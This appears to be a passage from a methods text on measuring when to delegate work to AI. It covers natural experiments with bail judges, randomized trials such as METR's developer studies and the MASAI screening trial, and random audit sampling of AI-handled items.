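When a court assigns judges to cases by rota, each judge sees roughly the same mix of arrestees. A lenient judge will then release many people whom a strict judge would have detained, and their behaviour after release can be observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this fact to compare algorithms with judges in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which gave the problem its name, and called their method contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 arrestees, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 95 skip court or commit a crime.

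1. Take the 1,000 arrestees who went to the lenient judge. She released 900 of them, and the court knows how all 900 behaved.
2. Rank the 900 by the risk that the algorithm predicts.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had detained them. This leaves 700, the number the strict judge released.
4. Count how many of the 700 skipped court or committed a crime. If the number is 80, the algorithm did better than the strict judge by 15 cases per 1,000 arrestees.

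The method doesn't require guessing how a detained person would have behaved. But it can't evaluate any rule that would release more than 90% of arrestees, because the lenient judge released no more than that. The algorithm also benefits from the 100 detentions she had already made. If she had good reasons for them that the algorithm couldn't see, the algorithm will look better than it would have alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the approach relies on cases where people disagree, so it can't help with arrestees whom every judge would detain.

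*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the chance assignment of judges, along with other methods, to estimate how much better an algorithm could choose whom to jail. In simulations, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may also care about more than overall crime, but the paper found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and calculated that racial disparities could fall at the same time.

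### Judges who override an algorithm

Letting judges choose when to rely on an algorithm is closer to delegation than replacing them with one. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. Following the recommendation resembles delegating the case, and overriding it resembles keeping the case.

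The data covered 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored defendants on recorded facts such as age and prior arrests, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. The 62 judges worked rotating shifts in a court that was open around the clock, so chance largely determined which judge heard a case among defendants arrested at the same time and place.

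An override isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge may simply want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

judge's effect = misconduct rate among defendants she released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share, lowest scores first

Misconduct here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but preferred a different release rate would have an effect of zero. A negative effect means the judge predicts misconduct better than the algorithm.

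The court's records contain the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions but not under the algorithm's, because the algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained. The algorithm's rate is the average misconduct rate if everyone with a score up to some cutoff were released. That average is the same for every judge because chance gave them similar defendants. If one judge had released everyone up to the cutoff, her record would contain this rate. To estimate it without such a judge, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of those defendants she released, fitted a line and extended it to 100%.

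The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and for that group the line reached a misconduct rate of 13.8%. That is the benchmark for a judge who releases about the same share of her defendants. If 17% of the people she released committed misconduct, she did 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. The researchers repeated the calculation for cutoffs with release rates from just under 70% to 100%, and joined the results with straight lines to get a benchmark for every judge.

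On average, misconduct was 2.4 points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better (standard error 6 points). Angelova and colleagues later published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* with the same main finding. Without the chance assignment, they could only have placed the share of judges who did worse between 0% and 98%, by filling in the missing outcomes with the best and worst possible values.

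The main risk comes from extending the lines. For example, if the most lenient judges were also the most skilled, their low misconduct rates could pull the line down and make the algorithm look too good. To check this, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and used worst-case values for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This check works well because at least one judge usually released everyone at the lower risk scores.

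They also report that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Surprisingly, it would mean that judges were detaining people who were safer than the ones they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 13.2 per 100 defendants. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have given 14.7 per 100. The 17 detained defendants would then account for only 1.5 of these, a rate of about 9%. The estimate of 14.7 has a standard error of 1.0, so the data are also compatible with detained defendants being somewhat riskier.

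Another objection is that judges might have had different goals. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might worry more about violence than about missed court dates. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% in every subgroup they tried by race, age, education and severity of the charge.

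### What sets the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to pick out the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as high-skill if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify. Still, misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm for the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher for the others. Given the overall average of 2.4 points higher, these figures imply that the high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases. The differences between judges also persisted. A judge predicted from the first half of her cases to do one point worse than the algorithm did about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

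High-skill judges did not override the algorithm less often than other judges, and the two groups did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with this many comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

The groups also used the information available to the algorithm similarly. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from that information. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the others did worse. This suggests that both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but only the high-skill judges used it well.

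Some of that information was in the reports the judges read. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely to release defendants with warning signs that did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no such change.

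These results bear on the earlier problem of assuming that people know nothing useful beyond what is in the log. Private knowledge helped some judges but hurt most of them, and how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not indicate whether it helped or hurt her.

High-skill judges were also 9.3 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment as a condition of release and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, some high-skill judges may get better results by improving defendants' behaviour rather than by predicting it. The researchers treat the decision as a choice between release and detention, so their comparison can't separate these two explanations.

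### Comparing workers who delegate different amounts

The same difficulty is much worse when people share work with an AI, because workers usually handle the tasks they don't delegate, and their own skill affects the outcomes. Suppose a company assigns tickets to workers at random, and an analyst treats workers who delegate a lot like lenient judges. Dividing the difference in two workers' success rates by the difference in the shares they delegate gives the effect of delegating a ticket only if workers affect outcomes solely through their choice to delegate.

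Suppose Ana and Ben each receive a random half of the 2,000 items. Both delegate 90% of easy items and get 90% of the rest right. Ana delegates 30% of hard items and Ben delegates 70%. As before, the AI gets 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones right.

| | Share delegated | Own accuracy on hard items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 60% | 70% | 81.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 80% | 82% |

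The extra items Ben delegates are all hard, and the AI does worse on hard items than either Ana or Ben, so delegating them lowers their chance of success. But Ben delegates 20 percentage points more of his items than Ana does and scores half a point higher, so dividing the two differences gives an apparent gain of 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 points, from delegating an item. This ratio is positive only because Ana is weaker than Ben at the work she keeps.

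The AI's results are easier to recover, because they don't depend on Ana's or Ben's own skill. Ben kept only 20% of his items, and the AI got 81.9% of the rest right. Since chance assignment gave him a typical mix of items, all-AI accuracy must be between 65.5% and 85.5%, apart from sampling error. Ana's log alone would give a range of 52.5% to 92.5%. Extending a line through the AI's success rates for both workers, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges, would give 76.25% at full delegation, which is almost four points below the true figure of 80%. Even the wider range assumes that both workers give the AI equally good instructions. Replay, where possible, would usually be a better source for this figure.

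The method does not recover all-human accuracy in the same way, because a worker who delegates almost nothing reveals only her own accuracy, and her colleagues may be more or less accurate.

The comparison makes more sense for dispatchers, who decide where each item goes but do none of the work. If Ana and Ben were dispatchers who sent the items they didn't give to the AI to the same group of people, and those people were as accurate as the person in the original example, Ana's items would score 85% and Ben's 82%. Dividing the 3-point drop by 0.2 gives −15 points, which is how much worse the AI is on hard items.

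Chance would still have to determine which dispatcher gets each item. Dispatchers also must not add notes that help whoever handles an item, save difficult items for the best people, or keep so many items that the people become overloaded. The ratio is easy to interpret only if the dispatcher who delegates more would delegate everything the other would, plus some extra items. That fails when dispatchers differ in how well they sort. For example, a third dispatcher who delegated 40% of items at random would score 83%. Ana delegates 20 points more and scores 2 points higher, which would suggest that delegating an item raises its chance of success by 10 points. But her advantage comes from choosing better items to delegate. Among the bail judges, too, those with similar release rates had very different rates of defendant misconduct.

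The analyst can judge the dispatchers without this ratio. When the items are comparable and the same people and AI do the work, 85% against 83% is a fair comparison of two allocations. To separate Ana's sorting from the amount she delegates, the analyst could compare her accuracy with that of random delegation at the same 60% rate. Random delegation would be 82% accurate, so her sorting adds 3 percentage points. Calculating the 82% requires knowing how accurate the AI would be on all the items and how accurate people would be on all of them. The analyst can estimate both well only if some dispatchers delegate nearly everything and others almost nothing.

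## Randomized trials of who handles the item

Natural experiments work only where chance already played some part in who handled each item. In a randomized trial, an evaluator introduces chance deliberately, for example by tossing a coin for each item. This removes confounding because people's reasons for preferring one party can't influence a coin toss. Evaluators can randomize several things, and what they can learn from the trial depends on which one they choose.

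### Allocation, permission and advice

The most direct trial assigns each item at random to the AI or the person. If a coin toss split the 2,000 items in the running example equally, the AI would get about 800 of its 1,000 right and the person about 850 of hers, matching their true rates of 80% and 85%. The evaluator doesn't need recorded features or a theory of how people delegate.

Many trials instead randomize whether a person may use AI. A person with permission still decides which items to hand over, so the trial compares the mixed team with all-human work. If permission makes no difference to the items she would keep anyway, then

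effect of permission = share delegated × average gain on delegated items

In the example, both sides are zero. The comparison doesn't measure how the AI would do on kept items, because a person handles those in both groups.

Evaluators can also randomize whether a person sees the AI's advice before making the final decision. This measures how much the advice improves her decisions. The AI never decides alone in such a trial, so an accurate AI will appear useless if people ignore it.

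In trials of permission, people may not do what the evaluator assigned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the group without AI may use AI tools anyway, because the tools are freely available. It recommends defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks, and giving the group without AI the same interface with the AI features switched off. Evaluators should still compare the groups as assigned, because dropping everyone who didn't comply would bring back the selection that random assignment removed.

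### Asking for a preference before the coin toss

Assigning items by coin toss alone shows that the person is five points more accurate than the AI on average, but not whether she is good at choosing what to delegate. To measure that, the evaluator can ask her who should handle each item and record her answer before tossing the coin. In the running example, the results would be as follows.

| Her stated choice | AI right | Person right | Gain from following her choice |
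|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delegate (1,200 items) | 525 of 600 | 525 of 600 | 0 points |
| Keep (800 items) | 275 of 400 | 325 of 400 | 12.5 points |

These are the average gains on delegated and kept items, which can't be calculated from an ordinary log. Their 95% confidence intervals are about ±4 and ±6 points, respectively. The evaluator can also calculate how the team would do if everyone followed her choices. Combining the AI's 87.5% on the items she wanted to delegate with her own 81.25% on the ones she wanted to keep gives 85%, as expected.

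Before a coin toss assigns the item, the evaluator has to ask the person whether she wants to do it herself or give it to the AI, because the result might change her answer. Someone who has just received a tedious item may decide that she had wanted the AI to do it.

This design can also detect private knowledge, which adjusting a log cannot do. In the earlier variation, the person could often tell which hard items the AI would get wrong, so the AI would have been right on only 40% of the hard items she kept, instead of 65%. In a trial, a coin flip would assign about 350 of those 700 items to the AI, which would get 140 right instead of about 228. The evaluator would see the difference without knowing what she had noticed. The number of misallocated items would remain unknown, because only one party still answers each item.

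The evaluator can also divide items at random into three groups. The AI handles the first, the person handles the second, and the person chooses who handles each item in the third. Gerta Rücker proposed a similar design for medical treatments in 1989. Dividing the team's five-point lead over the AI by the 40% of items that the person keeps again gives a gain of 12.5 points on those items. But dividing by 0.4 also magnifies the noise. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be 5.2 points, compared with 3.0 when the evaluator asks for a preference on every item.

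People can record their preferences quickly. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), 344 online participants clicked a button to choose a human or an AI worker for each of 63 tasks. The researchers expected the session to take 15 to 20 minutes, even with a minimum of five seconds per task. In a separate study, 905 people made the same kind of choice for tasks labelled as low, medium or high stakes. An evaluator could add a coin toss after each click to randomize who handles the task.

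Getting people to choose carefully is the harder problem. If a fair coin decides who handles the item regardless of what the person chooses, she has little reason to think about her choice. She may also put less effort into items she wanted to hand over. The trial would then understate both her judgment and her ability.

### Reassigning a small share of items

An organisation can reduce these problems by following people's choices nearly all the time and reversing a small share at random. Suppose the evaluator reverses 5% of choices in the running example. About 60 items that the person wanted to delegate go back to her, and about 40 that she wanted to keep go to the AI. Returning the 60 items doesn't change accuracy on average, but the AI gets about five fewer of the 40 right than she would have. The team's accuracy falls from 85% to 84.75%, compared with 82.5% if a fair coin toss decided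 who handled each item.

This lottery takes longer, however. After 2,000 items, the estimated gain from keeping items would have a standard error of 7.5 points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish the true gain of 12.5 points from zero. Matching the precision of the fair coin toss would take about 12,000 items. But it would cause about 30 wrong answers in total instead of 50, because the many items on which the evaluator follows the person's choice provide a large comparison group without adding wrong answers. Continuing the lottery also lets the evaluator see whether the gain changes when the company installs a new model.

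The share of choices reversed at random can vary between items. A company might reverse 10% of choices on routine tickets and 1% on expensive ones, as long as it records each probability and weights the results accordingly.

Reassignment becomes hard to justify when a wrong answer could seriously hurt someone. Researchers who run medical trials usually need to be uncertain about which treatment is better. If a radiologist keeps a scan because she suspects the AI will miss a tumour, her choice is a reason not to reassign it. The evaluator could let her exempt such scans before the lottery, but the results would then exclude the decisions she was surest about, which may be her best ones. In some settings the law also requires a person to decide.

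Randomly returning some delegated items to people is easier to defend than randomly giving the AI items that people kept, because the main drawback is the extra time it takes people. It measures the gain on delegated items. Replay can often estimate the gain on kept items, so combining the two methods would give both figures without letting the AI act on anything a person wanted to keep.

### Bail hearings with and without a recommendation

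The Dane County trial, used earlier as an example of unscored decisions, randomized whether the judge saw the risk formula's recommendation. The judge decided every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, 943 without the recommendation and 948 with it. The table shows the counts they report.

| Formula's recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
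|---|---|---:|---:|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 75.5%. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the recommendation, so it had more effect on which arrestees had to pay than on how many did.

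To learn whether those changes improved decisions, the researchers had to account for the missing outcomes. They count a decision as wrong if the judge releases someone on a bond who then offends, or demands cash bail from someone who would not have offended on a bond. Court records show only the first kind of error.

Random assignment gets around this. Let q be the share of arrestees who would not offend if released on a bond. Each of them either gets a bond, in which case the court observes the good conduct, or has to post cash bail, which is an error. So

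unnecessary cash bail = q − (released and did not offend)

and

wrong decisions = (released and offended) + q − (released and did not offend)

The value of q is unknown, but chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, so q is the same in both groups apart from sampling error. Subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 arrestees in each group.

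| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released on a bond, did not offend | 600 | 620 |
| Released on a bond, offended | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong decisions if q is 70% | 250 | 210 |
| Wrong decisions if q is 80% | 350 | 310 |

The advice prevents 40 wrong decisions whatever the value of q. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also derive limits for each error rate separately. In this example, the number of wrong decisions could be from 170 to 400 without advice and from 130 to 360 with it. Someone who looked only at these overlapping ranges would miss that the difference is exactly 40.

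The calculation requires no assumptions about why the judge demanded bail in each case, but the recommendation must affect arrestees only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told arrestees their risk scores and this changed their behaviour. Advice in one case also must not affect decisions in others, which is less certain because the same judge heard cases with and without recommendations. If the judge learned from the recommendations what the formula treats as risky and used this in cases without them, the trial would understate the effect of the advice.

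### Why the formula alone is harder to judge

The trial had no group in which the formula decided. When the judge and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. Among the 943 cases without advice, the court's records can settle every disagreement except the 89 in which the judge demanded bail and the formula recommended a bond.

Depending on who was right in those 89 cases, the formula could have anywhere from 89 more errors than the judge to 89 fewer, so the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range 19 percentage points wide. In the other group, where the judge had seen the recommendation, the judge overruled a proposed bond in only 70 cases, so the court observed the conduct of more of the people whom the formula would release. Since the two groups are alike on average, this narrows the range to 15 points or less.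 The range can't shrink to zero, because both groups include people whom the formula would have released and the judge did not.

With new crimes as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect of the advice on the judge's error rate, overall or for any subgroup by race or sex. They also found that the formula alone would impose unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge, across the whole range of possible values. They found no clear difference in how often the two would release people who go on to offend.

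The researchers conclude that the formula performs worse than the judge, but over the whole sample the data support this only if demanding cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Many people would consider the release worse. With those weights the trial doesn't show which performs better, although the formula didn't come out ahead under any weighting the researchers tried.

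The definition of a wrong decision is also narrow because it depends only on what an arrestee would do on a bond. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for someone who would have offended either way. The researchers present the results as an illustration because the data are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases.

The same method works for any algorithm that can process the old cases. The researchers gave Llama3, an open language model from Meta, the information the formula uses and asked it for a decision in each case. Llama3 also would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge.

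They also searched for a rule about when the judge should follow the formula, which would amount to delegating those cases. To be cautious, they looked for cases where following it would help even if every unknown outcome were unfavorable to the formula. The resulting rule covered only arrestees with relatively high scores for missing court and for new crime, plus a warning flag for violence. It lowered the worst-case error rate by 0.4 percentage points, so delegating offered little benefit.

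### Developers with and without permission to use AI

Trials that randomize whether people may use AI are common in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed the tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined, for each task, whether they could use AI.

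Fixing the task list before randomization matters because AI can change what counts as a task. A developer who splits one change into three completes more tasks without doing more work. The forecasts are also close to stated preferences, since they show where each developer expected AI to save the most time.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Using AI was optional, so developers who knew when it would save time could have avoided the slowdown by using it only then. Either they misjudged where it would save time, or they used it for another reason, such as making the work less tiring. The trial can't show whether handing over whole tasks would have worked better, because the developers mostly used AI as an assistant within a code editor.

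### Tasks that never reached the coin toss

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. The data cover 57 developers, ten of them from the first experiment, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust this kind of measurement.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
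|---|---:|---:|
| First experiment | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both are also consistent with no effect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) overstates the evidence when it says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration".

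The larger problem is that some tasks are missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would take 20 hours without it. Other developers declined to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

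The coin toss still gives a fair comparison on the tasks that developers submitted, but that comparison no longer describes their work as a whole. Suppose the person in the running example withheld the 900 easy items she most wanted to delegate. On the remaining 1,100, a coin toss would correctly show her to be 13 points more accurate than the AI, although her lead across all 2,000 is five points. A company could avoid this by drawing items from its queue instead of asking workers to submit them, or it could at least record which items people held back.

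Dropping tasks after the toss is worse, because it makes the two groups of tasks different. Some developers in the second experiment were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. For example, half of a developer's tasks might take two hours with or without AI, and the other half two hours with AI but 20 without. If she abandons the 20-hour tasks whenever she can't use AI, every task she completes will have taken two hours, and AI will appear to save no time.

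METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers. That is plausible, since the missing tasks seem to be those where AI helps most. But some of the other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. If so, the difference in time doesn't capture the full effect of AI on their work.

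METR proposed six ways forward:

- shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people comply;
- observational data, such as transcripts of developers working with agents;
- questionnaires combined with studies of how developers spend their time;
- fixed tasks that everyone does;
- tests of what agents can do alone;
- randomizing developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing.

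The last of these would give developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more people to detect the same effect. Observational data would bring back the confounding that the trial was meant to remove.

METR has since tried two of the others. In its May 2026 survey, respondents' median estimates were that AI raised the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure, and their speed 3 times (METR, 2026). METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025, when the developers in the first experiment were working more slowly with it. The groups and measures differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but those developers also believed that AI was saving them time.

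METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Each participant was randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing. But the pilot compared two AI systems on one task, so it can't show whether a person should have delegated the work. METR also labels the note as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

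### AI triage in breast-cancer screening

Swedish researchers avoided most of these selection problems in the MASAI trial of mammography screening by randomizing the whole screening process for each woman. Unlike in the German PRAIM study, radiologists couldn't choose which examinations got AI support. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, or to screening with AI.

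In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A person therefore still read every examination, and the AI replaced the second reading for most of them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

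*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results after following the women for two years. These results add the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
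| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to consider AI-supported screening no worse if the data ruled out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. Interval cancers fell by an estimated 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the AI group narrowly met the standard. The difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be due to chance, although headlines from AusDoc and Lund University present the decrease as established. The trial provides stronger evidence that radiologists did far less reading without a large rise in missed cancers.

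The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Based on the published figures, screening detected about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because randomization made the groups similar, most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have grown, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting those raises measured sensitivity without helping the patient.

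The trial also measures the process as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of removing a second reader from the effect of marking suspicious areas, or show whether 9 was the right cutoff. To learn more about the cutoff, researchers could run the software on the standard group's images and compare women with the same score in both groups. Among women who scored 9, for example, this would show whether one radiologist with AI support did as well as two without it. However, interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size might not give a clear answer for a single score.

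## Random audit samples of handled items

An audit leaves the allocation unchanged, whereas a randomized trial changes who handles some of the items. After the AI and the person have finished, the evaluator draws some items at random, obtains an answer to each from the party that didn't handle it, and scores both answers against a reference answer. If the second answer is independent of the first, the evaluator can tell whether each audited item was misallocated, which isn't possible with a trial.

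An audit of 200 delegated items from the running example would contain, on average, 160 that both parties get right, 15 that only the AI gets right, 15 that only the person gets right and 10 that neither gets right. These are the same proportions as in the full table of outcomes.

### Complaints, escalations and low confidence

Organisations usually check the AI's work when a customer complains, a colleague escalates a case or the model's reported confidence is low. These checks help find errors to fix, but they give a poor estimate of how common errors are, because the labels are again selective: whether an item gets checked is related to how well it was handled.

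Suppose customers complain about 40% of the AI's 150 failures and 2% of its 1,050 successes. The company then receives 81 complaints, of which 60 are justified, so the AI was wrong on 74% of the items the company checked. If the company instead counts every item without a justified complaint as a success, it calculates a failure rate of 5%. The true rate is 12.5%, which the company can't infer from either figure.

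Assuming that customers who don't complain were served well is the same mistake as assuming that untested patients are healthy, which Chang and Wiens study. They point out that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend tests for women less often and widen the gap. Similarly, if some customers rarely complain, the AI could appear to serve them well, and the company could then send it more of their tickets.

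If the company checks only low-confidence items, nobody reviews the answers the AI was confident about, so the company can't tell how many of those are wrong or whether the confidence score is useful.

### Delegated and kept items

A company that worries about its AI may audit only the delegated items. Such an audit can show that people delegated too much, but not that they delegated too little, because only the kept items contain evidence of that. In the example, the audit could find some of the 90 delegated items that the person should have handled, but none of the 50 kept items that the AI should have handled.

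With 200 audited items from each side, the evaluator would estimate that 7.5% of delegated items and 6.25% of kept items are misallocated, with 95% margins of about 3.7 and 3.4 percentage points. Weighting these rates by each side's share of all items (60% delegated, 40% kept) gives an overall rate of 7%, with a margin of 2.6 points. Where replay works, most of the extra human work is answering the delegated items.

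### How many items to audit

For a simple random sample of n items, the 95% margin on a share p is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 7.5% of delegated items are misallocated, an audit of 200 items has a margin of error of 3.7 points, so a typical audit would put the share somewhere between 4% and 11%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 670 items. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many items.

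These numbers apply to a long stream of work and are almost the same for 100,000 items as for 100 million. If the evaluator cares only about the 1,200 delegated items already in the log, auditing about 430 is enough for a 2-point margin, because it leaves fewer items unknown. But a manager deciding how to delegate next month's work needs the larger number, and about ten times that number for a 2-point margin on each of ten kinds of ticket.

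The number of items to audit also depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. The same 200 delegated items would estimate the average gain from delegating with a margin of 5.4 points, since both kinds of disagreement between the parties add noise. An audit would still need fewer items than a trial. Auditing about 410 items would measure the gain as precisely as assigning all 1,200 by coin toss, because the audit compares both parties on the same items.

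A random sample can become unrepresentative if reviewers skip some of the items. If they skip 20 of 200 sampled items because they are too tedious or lack documentation, and 14 of the other 180 are misallocated, the misallocated share of the full sample could be anywhere from 7% to 17%. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range if reviewers skipped the same proportion of it.

### Unequal chances and the weights that undo them

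An evaluator who expects more misallocations among some items can audit a larger share of those items. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the items into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose that, of the 90 misallocated delegated items in the example, 30 are easy and 60 are hard, which is 3.3% of the 900 easy items and 20% of the 300 hard ones. An audit of 120 easy and 80 hard items would, on average, give the following results.

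| Difficulty | Delegated | Audited | Weight | Misallocated in audit | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 900 | 120 | 7.5 | 4 | 30 |
| Hard | 300 | 80 | 3.75 | 16 | 60 |
| All | 1,200 | 200 | | 20 | 90 |

Each item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, as in inverse propensity weighting, and the evaluator knows that chance exactly. Without the weights, the estimate would be 20 of 200, or 10%, when the true share is 7.5%.

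Using difficulty narrows the margin of error only slightly, from 3.7 points to 3.3. This is worth doing because difficulty is already in the log, but it wouldn't justify building a new system to measure difficulty. The chance of being audited can also vary from item to item, as long as the evaluator records each chance and none is zero.

### Rare and costly errors

Suppose the AI makes a serious error, such as closing the wrong customer's account, on 0.5% of delegated items. A random audit of 200 of these items would contain one such error on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

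The rate of serious errors can be above zero even if an audit finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no serious errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, roughly 3/n. After a clean audit of 200 items, the limit is 1.5%, three times the true rate in this example. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to audit about 3,000 items and find no serious errors.

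Estimating a rare rate also requires a large sample. Auditing 190 items is enough to estimate a rate of 7.5% to within half its value, but the same relative precision for a rate of 0.5% takes about 3,000 items.

Oversampling suspicious items can reduce the amount of auditing needed if those items are more likely to contain errors. Suppose an automatic check flags 10% of delegated items and catches 80% of the serious errors. The serious error rate is then 4% among flagged items and about 0.1% among the rest. The next table compares ways to audit 3,000 items.

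| Sample | 95% margin on the 0.5% rate |
|---|---:|
| Simple random | 0.25 points |
| Half flagged, half unflagged, useful flag | 0.18 points |
| Half flagged, half unflagged, useless flag | 0.32 points |

A useful flag makes the audit about as precise as one nearly twice the size. A flag unrelated to errors makes it less precise than simple random sampling, because the company spends half its effort on a tenth of the items, where errors are no more common than elsewhere. Even with a useful flag, the unflagged half of the sample matters most. It would contain only one or two serious errors, against about 60 in the flagged half, but each would count nine times as much in the estimate. If the auditor dropped the unflagged half to save money, the audit would again cover only items that already looked suspicious.

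### Sampling the documents nobody read

Lawyers routinely do a version of this audit. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search a huge collection of files for responsive documents, meaning those relevant to the other side's requests. In technology-assisted review (TAR), software predicts which documents are responsive, people read the most promising ones, and the rest go unread. The unread documents resemble delegated items, and the ones people read resemble kept items.

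An elusion test estimates what the software missed. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, defines the test as a random sample of all documents not slated for production or human review. The elusion rate is the share of the sample that is responsive. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to a review tool, calls it the "error rate of the discard pile".

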